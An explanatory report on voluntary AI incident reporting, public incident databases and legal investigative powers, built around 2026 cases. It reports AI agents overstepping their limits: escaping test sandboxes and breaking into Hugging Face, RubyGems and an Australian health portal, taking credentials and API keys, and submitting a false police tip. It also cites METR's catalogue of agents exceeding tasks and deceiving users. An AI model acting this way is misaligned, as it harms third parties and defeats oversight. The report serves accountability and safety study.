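# Voluntary AI incident reporting and the legal power to investigate

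## What incident reports and investigations are for

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computer systems of outside companies during tests run by the agents' developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The public depended on those developers for most of the facts.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had detected the intrusion and announced that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model drove the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. That news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models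 had entered the systems of three organisations, the first of them in April, and that the two Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose such events and what outsiders learn, as Branch (2026) complained that same week in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*.

Outsiders can learn about an AI failure mainly through reports and investigations. Someone who knows of the failure may report it to an official body or a public database, or make it public themselves. Someone may also investigate it, sometimes with a legal right to evidence that the company would rather withhold. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long used both methods, but most of the arrangements for AI are new.

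### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. In the most serious case that Anthropic found, its model Claude took login credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of a political deepfake, a convincing AI-generated fake of a real person, that social media platforms remove before it spreads. The paper counts near misses as incidents, but other writers do not. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition as of July 2025, so two tallies of "AI incidents" may cover different kinds of events.

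A voluntary report is one that no law requires, such as an airline pilot's confidential note about a mistake in the cockpit. Mandatory reports are required by law, usually when harm passes some threshold and within a deadline. For example, a medical device maker must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about malfunctions. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats citizen reporting as a separate category, in which the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they have seen. Their reports are also voluntary, but they seldom have inside knowledge.

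In an investigation, someone examines evidence to check an account, find causes or determine whether a company obeyed the law. A company can investigate itself, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts, the stored records of what its agents did.

Legal investigative powers are enforceable rights to obtain documents, data, testimony or physical access from someone who may not want to give them. The best-known example is the subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce evidence or testify. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2 October 2026) reports that California's attorney general served one on OpenAI to get more detail about the security of its models.

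Irreversible harm is harm that no later repair or payment can undo, such as a death. The uncontrolled spread of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is also irreversible because anyone who has a copy can run it and copy it again. A stolen password is different because its owner can change it.

### Learning and accountability

An incident report may help people learn how to prevent a repeat. It may also help them hold someone to account, through a penalty or an order to put things right. Most people want both, but it is hard for the same reporting channel to do both.

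The person who knows most about a failure is often someone who helped cause it, such as the engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet. For others to learn from that person's report, the person has to name the mistake, say when it happened and admit what they knew at the time. Those details would also be strong evidence in a lawsuit, so someone who expects to be fined or sued has reason to write less, or nothing. Wei and Heim describe a voluntary scheme in which the people responsible report directly to a regulator, and which would collect nothing worth learning from if the prospect of fines kept them from reporting. They found that systems meant to support both learning and accountability are rare in practice.

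Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Wei and Heim (2026), in the conference version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if litigants could not obtain them through legal discovery. Physicians may not act as they predicted, however. Wei and Heim also cite research on cybersecurity suggesting that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which is worse than not reporting because it leaves later investigators with less to find.

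The events of 2026 show both purposes applied to the same kind of failure. Anthropic invoked a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering custom of looking for causes without looking for culprits, and committed to approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) focused on fault, announcing on 24 August a subpoena to OpenAI over what the office called the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". In the subpoena, the office defined the events under investigation partly by citing OpenAI's own blog post. That post had led to the most useful sort of learning by prompting Anthropic's search, and it had also given a state law officer a starting point.

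Outside investigators who depend on a company's goodwill face the same pressure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its investigators acknowledged that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers cannot tell how it applies to each decision.

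Penalties can also prevent harm, but in a different way. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are only a rough measure of breaches, but the companies that used the loophole reported only what the law required, so asking them to report voluntarily would not have worked.

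Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both aims may take separate systems. In aviation, for instance, NASA collects confidential reports and has no power to punish the airlines. Such an arrangement is easiest to set up for near misses, because nobody has been hurt and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not suffer for it. Near misses are also common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody has established whether AI failures follow a similar ratio.

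### Seven design choices

Setting up a reporting system requires decisions beyond its purpose. Wei and Heim developed a seven-dimension framework from the literature on incident reporting and applied it to safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and rail.

| Dimension | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Why the system exists | Learning; accountability |
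| Actors | Who sends reports and who receives them | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | What kind of harm counts | Safety; rights; security |
| Stage of risk | How close to harm an event must come | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether reporting is a choice | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Open; confidential; anonymous |
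| Action after the report | What the recipient does with it | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit or investigation; regulatory action |

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often skipped several of these dimensions. Only three of the 30 articles that Wei and Heim coded addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 18 left open whether reporting would be mandatory, so an engineer could not tell from a proposal with both gaps whether reporting is safe.

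The choices also constrain one another. Wei and Heim classified 28 existing systems and found that the goal closely follows who reports. All four systems for industry employees aim at learning, and all six for members of the public aim at accountability. This makes sense because an employee may have something to confess, while a member of the public usually has a complaint. The six systems for companies are split evenly between the two goals. The FDA runs one of each kind for makers of medical devices. Wei and Heim class its main reporting system, which can lead to audits and regulatory action, under accountability. They class its programme of voluntary summary reports on malfunctions, for which the only listed consequence is publication, under learning.

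Two of the dimensions need some care when applied to AI, and the first is the type of incident. Wei and Heim define a safety incident as one in which a system harms people, property or the environment outside it, and a security incident as one in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. The third type, rights incidents, involves violations of legal, civil or human rights. The Hugging Face breach was a security incident for Hugging Face, but it fits the definition of a safety incident for OpenAI, whose models broke in. OpenAI nevertheless published its account under the heading "Security". A reporting scheme limited to one type of incident could easily fail to cover the party that knows more about what happened.

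The other is the stage of risk. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, and a situation is a hazard in a setting where that harm could happen. In Anthropic's case, the hazard was a model able to break into networks, and the situation arose when a misconfiguration gave the test machines a live internet connection. A run that found the connection and went no further would have been a near miss, and the entry into a real company's database was a harm event. Wei and Heim reason that people can detect incidents by the resulting harm or near harm, whereas finding a hazard beforehand takes deliberate testing. But two of the victims in Anthropic's case did not know they had been harmed. When an AI agent quietly does damage inside a network, the developer's transcripts may be the first place anyone sees it, and a reporting system that relies on victims will miss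 it.

### Reporting and investigating, by choice and under compulsion

In this framework, "voluntary or mandatory" describes how a report comes in, and an investigation is one possible next step. Wei and Heim's review doesn't cover how investigations are conducted. But an investigator may also come by invitation or with legal authority, so either kind of report could lead to either kind of investigation.

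| | By choice | Under legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Submissions to the AI Incident Database | Developers' reports under California's SB 53 |
| Investigation | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI |

The AI Incident Database is a private project that filters and publishes submissions from the public. Contributions are voluntary, and Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society, not from the companies whose systems failed.

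SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report certain safety and security incidents to the state government. The companies write these reports themselves, and a duty to report does not alone give the state a way to check them. The law also provides a hotline for voluntary reports from the public.

METR's inquiry was much more detailed than any database entry could be. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from more than a thousand transcripts. Under the agreed terms, OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the engagement. METR listed the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned fixes among the matters out of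 scope.

In Alabama, the investigator set the scope of the inquiry. The Alabama Attorney General ordered OpenAI to appear with documents, and defined the intrusion to include the events in the company's post and anything relating to them. The order defines OpenAI to include its officers, board members and affiliates. A subpoena establishes what an official has demanded, but the recipient may still contest it or answer badly. When US car-safety officials investigated suspected defects under unclear disclosure rules, manufacturers denied that the defects existed and gave confusing replies. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same defects.

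Some inquiries fall between voluntary reporting and compulsory investigation. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, asking for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" of the breach. Such a letter lacks the legal force of a subpoena, but a company that receives one from a Senate subcommittee has to consider what might follow if it refuses.

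In a paper that predates the 2026 breaches, CSET proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting under one common standard, with a separate, independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. CSET argued that each kind of reporting has gaps when used alone, citing US healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reports left incidents unrecorded and produced data that nobody could compare.

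## How shared AI incident databases collect and publish reports

The AI Incident Database added the Hugging Face breach as entry 1604 on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The entry, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), now draws on 12 sources. The earliest is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July. The others are two posts by OpenAI, eight news stories, and a technical reconstruction by a start-up called Parse.

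### From news story to database entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a source through a web form, giving its address, title, author, dates and full text. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some search for cases or set up keyword alerts, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, who edited entry 1604, has contributed 902 new incidents, the most of any contributor listed on the database's *About* page. Anonymous submitters come second, with 156 between them.

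An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped to cause it, and harm or near harm, with at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the AI system's role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The Hugging Face breach easily meets these criteria. If OpenAI's models had cheated on their test without leaving the test network, editors would probably have rejected the case, because they normally exclude errors that stay inside testing.

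The database counts near misses as incidents, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. For example, it would include a case where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

The editor must also check whether the event is already in the database. Any later article, lawsuit or official finding about a known event goes into the existing entry. Parse's reconstruction, published on 25 September, is therefore part of entry 1604 and does not count as another incident. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, which its executive director, McGregor (2026), presented to a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* put the number of incidents at 1,460 in April,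 about a quarter of the number of reports.

An editor writes a title and a summary of about 500 characters for each incident, chooses a date, and tags the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors check that the sources support the entry, but they do not investigate whether the sources are right. Atherton and McGregor describe the contents as "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm". In entry 1604, the editors still write that OpenAI's models "allegedly" reached Hugging Face's production systems, although OpenAI has admitted the breach.

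The summary of entry 1604 lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. But one of the entry's sources, a Reuters story, reports that the agent also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, and a Wired story reports that it hacked several other third-party accounts and services. The entry's 12 sources include neither METR's investigation nor the Alabama subpoena, even though Atherton and McGregor count independent assessments and official inquiries as responses that editors can attach.

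Editors can also classify incidents with optional sets of standard labels, including one from CSET for types of harm. MIT's AI Incident Tracker adds more labels by running the database's reports through a language model, which rates severity in ten categories of harm and suggests possible causes. The tracker's developers found that the model's labels match expert consensus about as well as two human experts' labels match each other. This suggests that the labels are reliable, but the model works only from the same public reports.

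### Other public collections

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to collect incidents from the news. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. The software then works through them in four steps:

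1. Language models made by OpenAI sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models repeat the exercise for each article, and the most common label wins.
3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and labels the harm, the country and the people or organisations affected.
4. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

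The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. The two databases' totals are hard to compare because the OECD calls an event an "incident" only if it led to actual harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

Nobody at the OECD verifies the news stories, and the organisation warns that entries may contain errors. A model wrote the summary for the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), which doesn't use the word "allegedly". Unlike the summary of entry 1604, it mentions that OpenAI failed to notice the breach for days and that the FBI became involved. But the monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate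 event. A human editor connected Parse's reconstruction with the original entry, but the software probably would not have, because the reconstruction came out two months after OpenAI's announcement.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human curators. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now open to the public and independent of government and industry. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, such as a backlash against a company's secrecy about an algorithm. Reviewers check submissions against the repository's criteria, and AIAAIC publishes the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can copy. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC promises confidentiality but requires the sender's real name and links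 to trusted coverage, which an engineer reporting a failure that had never made the news would not have.

### What companies share in private

Some schemes try to collect information that has not reached the news. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, accepts reports about any company's products when they concern adversarial incidents, in which someone attacks or manipulates an AI system. The Hugging Face breach would not fit this category neatly, because OpenAI's models were the attackers. McGregor told the NIST workshop that cooperating on security is commercially simpler than cooperating on accidents, because accident data also bears on product liability.

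The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a scheme for AI developers alone. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and six companies have been trying it out: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists three kinds of information that they may share:

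- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and autonomous action

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum notes that, besides the usual fear of penalties and lawsuits, companies may worry about losing ground to competitors.

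The Frontier Model Forum reports that the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. It gives no examples or count of what the companies shared and mentions no accuracy checks. In a company-by-company review in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the details of the agreement's implementation unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, yet it was OpenAI's public announcement that prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. OpenAI may have told the other members something earlier, but outsiders can't tell.

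METR gathered material from inside companies and published much of it. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, so METR's definition of an incident does not require harm.

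Only two of the 44 cases came from companies' private reports, which METR anonymized and published. METR found 18 in its own tests of models that companies had shared. The remaining 24 came from public documents, including 21 from the "system cards" that Anthropic publishes about its new models. Anthropic's large share may be due more to its openness than to its models.

METR scored each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to deceive people. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion applies only to the cases METR knew about, and METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or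 kept to themselves.

| Collection | Source of reports | Who can read it | Are the facts verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly news stories | Anyone | No, but editors check entries against their sources |
| OECD monitor | News articles chosen by software | Anyone | No |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions with links to coverage | Anyone | Reviewers check that submissions meet its criteria |
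| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | The Forum describes no check |
| METR's catalogue | METR's tests, public documents and two private reports | Anyone | METR observed 18 of the 44 cases itself |

### What a report should contain

In January 2025 CSET set out the common standard it had called for. Its "key components" are based on existing AI databases and on incident reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. They include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET designed the list for mandatory reports but also recommended it as a template for voluntary ones.

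The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out a template for reporting AI incidents across countries. The OECD's monitor already fills in some of the template's fields from news stories, including the country, the industry and the people affected. Other fields in the monitor cover the AI model's properties, the data it used, its task, and any steps to limit the harm, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026). The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, using the framework as the form.

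For the Hugging Face breach, news stories and company posts answer most of CSET's questions, but outsiders can supply little of the technical data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) likewise says that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while the companies that build or run a system can collect detailed data about it.

Proposals differ on how much information reporting forms should require. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a registry for AI agents in which every record must describe the mechanism of the failure. The AI Incident Database has only optional fields for some of this information. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) recommends forms with room for as much information as possible but very few required answers, so that companies don't have to worry about leaking secrets. Someone who has only read about an incident in a newspaper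 can't describe the mechanism, and a company that could describe it may leave an optional field blank. It would be reasonable to require more from the company than from the newspaper reader.

In May 2026 NIST presented work on ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard that would list the data elements for reporting AI incidents. The work has drawn on schemes for cybersecurity, medical devices and consumer products, and on California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

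### How people use the databases

Researchers use shared incident databases to study AI risks and failures. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks developers had reported for their own models with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *When AI Fails, What Works?* combined 9,705 news articles from that database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC to classify how organisations respond to failures.

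A single well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's 44 cases included agents that had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. METR published the cases two months before OpenAI's models escaped from theirs and broke into Hugging Face. Companies had therefore been warned, but publishing cases does not compel anyone to act on them.

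Databases also supply test cases for software that handles incident reports. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) used the AI Incident Database to study how software could match new reports to the incidents they describe. Editors have already matched thousands of reports by hand, so researchers can compare a program's matches with theirs.

Tags help people notice similar failures at different companies. On its page for developers of AI agents, the AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach alongside a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director at Meta despite instructions to stop. The damage was very different, but both agents went beyond limits that people had set. Atherton and McGregor caution that related incidents do not necessarily have the same cause, and that a company may appear often because it has many products.

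Incident databases have also begun to inform rules and policy. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must monitor these databases and other outside sources for signs of serious incidents. For policymakers, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked which were getting more or less coverage. Raw totals are a poor guide to danger, partly because many failures never reach the news. In addition, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor was rising but that their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable, so much of the rise may come from the growth of AI news in general.

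### A national hub for voluntary reports

Croxton and colleagues argue that the AI Incident Database and the OECD probably capture only a small fraction of incidents, because they depend on the media. They add that both projects could end if their organisations withdrew support. They propose instead that the US Congress establish by law a national AI Incident Reporting Hub, which would accept voluntary reports from companies, researchers and the public.

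NIST would probably run the hub, since it works closely with industry and has no power to punish companies. Only government agencies would see sensitive details of AI systems, and people could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. To encourage contributions, the hub could offer earlier or fuller access to its data to companies that share redacted versions of their own incidents with other contributors. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year. A mandatory US programme for cyber incidents received $73.9 million in the 2024 fiscal year.

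Confidentiality would be the main difficulty, because the hub's staff might pass incidents on to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues want steps to minimise retribution against companies that report voluntarily, but they specify none that would bind those agencies. A company's lawyers would want that protection settled before they approved a report. Under the proposal, NIST could ask for important information missing from a report but could not require the company to provide it.

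McGregor prefers many databases, run by different organisations for different purposes, that all share their data. He argues that AI has too many capabilities and possible misuses for anyone to tackle as a single subject. The hub would be compatible with this approach if it shared what it collected, but its promises of confidentiality would limit what it could share.

Federal work was at an early stage in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) cites the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response procedures. This is different from creating a place to report incidents. The NIST workshop where Raunak and Cihon spoke was still exploring how to define and classify AI incidents.

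### Reporting beyond the frontier developers

A hub or a law could still miss important incidents if it concentrated on the companies that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make this argument about New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would rather judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, which tools it can use and where it is deployed. They note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026.

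Matias and Zhang's strongest example involves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer would have no transcripts to search, unlike Anthropic after the Hugging Face breach. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of deployment, including companies that build products on a model and companies that use those products. They also call for cheaper ways to report and strong standards on conflicts of interest.

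As the OpenClaw case shows, the public databases already accept incidents from anywhere in that chain, as long as someone makes them public. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and METR's report covered inside information, but only from a few large developers. The Forum warns that overly broad definitions can bury serious incidents under many minor ones, and extending that kind of reporting to thousands of smaller companies could create the same problem. Common standards would make the volume of reports easier to manage, but Matias and Zhang found that none yet existed for AI incidents.

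## What voluntary reports leave out

A database can hold only what reaches it. An incident can drop out at any of four steps between the harmful event and a useful public record:

1. Someone has to detect the event.
2. Someone has to recognise it as an AI incident. The victim of a break-in may mistake an AI agent for a human hacker.
3. Someone who knows about it has to report it.
4. The report has to describe the event fully enough for others to learn from it.

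Each step acts as a filter with a pass rate, which is the share of events that get through. If N is the number of events and p₁ to p₄ are the four pass rates, then

expected full reports = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each rate applies only to the events that passed the previous filter, so four filters that each let through 80% of events would together let through 41%.

### Why the worse company can look better

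Suppose two companies differ only in how many events they detect and how many of those they report. Both recognise every event they detect and fully describe every event they report.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 400 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share of detected events reported | 50% | 25% |
| Reports | 40 | 20 |

Firm B has four times as many events as Firm A but half as many reports. It looks better because it detects less and reports a smaller share of what it detects. If Firm A improved its monitoring enough to detect every event, it would publish 50 reports and look even worse.

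An empty record is weak evidence too. Suppose a company can expect 20 events a year, and 5% of events pass all the filters, so it publishes one report a year on average. If the events are unrelated, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and the chance of no reports in a given year is e⁻¹, or about 37%. That chance drops to 5% only when the expected number of reports reaches three, which at this pass rate takes 60 events. AI incidents can also come in bunches, because one badly configured test may affect many runs, and bunching makes years without reports more common for the same average.

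Changes in the filters can look like changes in safety. If a company's events fell from 200 to 100 while the share that passed all the filters rose from 5% to 30%, its reports would rise from 10 to 30. Something similar happened on a small scale at Anthropic. For its July announcement, the company relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The known total rose from three to four and the earliest known case moved back from April to January, although no new event had occurred. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the search behind all four cases at 481 million transcripts.

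### Measured under-reporting in medicine

Researchers have measured how many drug side effects go unreported. Reporting depends largely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists choosing to send in suspected cases, but researchers can also count side effects directly by monitoring patients, then compare the two figures. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 systematic review covered 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Underreporting was about equally high in hospitals and in the community, according to a later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

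Voluntary reporting can miss severe cases too. The same later review cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Estimating the true number of cases would mean multiplying the number of reports by 25 in Canada and by 1.4 at the Australian centre, so no single correction factor would work for both.

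A Finnish survey helps to separate two of the filters, recognising a drug reaction and reporting it. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 38% of 132 health professionals admitted that they had not always reported reactions they suspected. Fifty-five respondents had never reported a reaction, and 43 of them said they would have if they had noticed one. Some may have had no patients with reactions, but others probably saw reactions and did not recognise them.

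Comparing products fairly also requires a measure of how much people use them. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions that active monitoring found per 10,000 doses used. An equivalent for AI might be incidents per million agent runs, if every developer searched its runs in the same way. Anthropic has at least said how many runs it searched.

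The 94% figure should not be applied to AI. A doctor who reports a side effect mostly loses time, while an AI company that reports a break-in may end up in court, so companies could be less forthcoming than doctors. On the other hand, a developer that keeps its transcripts can search them again months later, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody can go back and watch a consultation.

### Who brought the incidents of 2026 to light

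In September and October 2026 the public learned of four more cases in which AI agents had misused other people's websites.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of packages on RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June 2026 | Unknown | Apparently not before the public report | Outside researchers, 11 September |
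| Access to an Australian government portal | June 2026 | August | 10 September | The prime minister, 24 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | The police and Anthropic, 9 October |
| US visa forms | Disputed | Apparently late September | 8 October | The New York Times, October |

On 11 and 12 May, AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems staff noticed the attack at once and stopped new sign-ups for four days, but nobody recognised it as an AI incident. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer and puzzled over why an attacker would go to such trouble to collect information from British local government sites that anyone could read.

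Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and an agent that picked less revealing names would have been harder to trace. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reported that the agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Kitts and colleagues also found that the RubyGems agents had tried to steal users' API keys, the codes that let a program act on someone's behalf.

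OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only after the researchers published. It said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks". Willison's blog post *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), which has the same title as the researchers' report, gives two possible explanations for the earlier silence. Either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and did not tell RubyGems. In the model above, the case dropped out of the process at either detection or reporting, and outsiders cannot tell which. Reuters, in a story carried by Outlook India as *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*, reported that OpenAI initially chose not to disclose some of its incidents, but did not specify whether RubyGems was one of them.

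An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and neither the government nor OpenAI noticed at the time. OpenAI found out in August while reviewing what it called "misaligned model activity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. It then notified the government through a general mailbox, and the message took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre. Even when a company sends a report, it can be delayed if nobody is assigned to receive it.

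Accounts differ on how much the agent obtained. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes access to "public and non-public files". OpenAI mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Both descriptions could be accurate, but OpenAI's leaves unclear whether the agent read non-public files or only saw their names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said three other government websites "may be impacted", but did not confirm that the agent had entered them.

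Anthropic's two cases came from the review it began in July. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the review looked first for incidents as severe as the earlier break-ins and later for milder ones. The results therefore depended on what the company counted as an incident. A search for hacking would miss the false police tip, for example. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

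In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the Philadelphia police call the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The police website's spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective ever saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a reporting deadline that started at discovery could have saved nine days at most.

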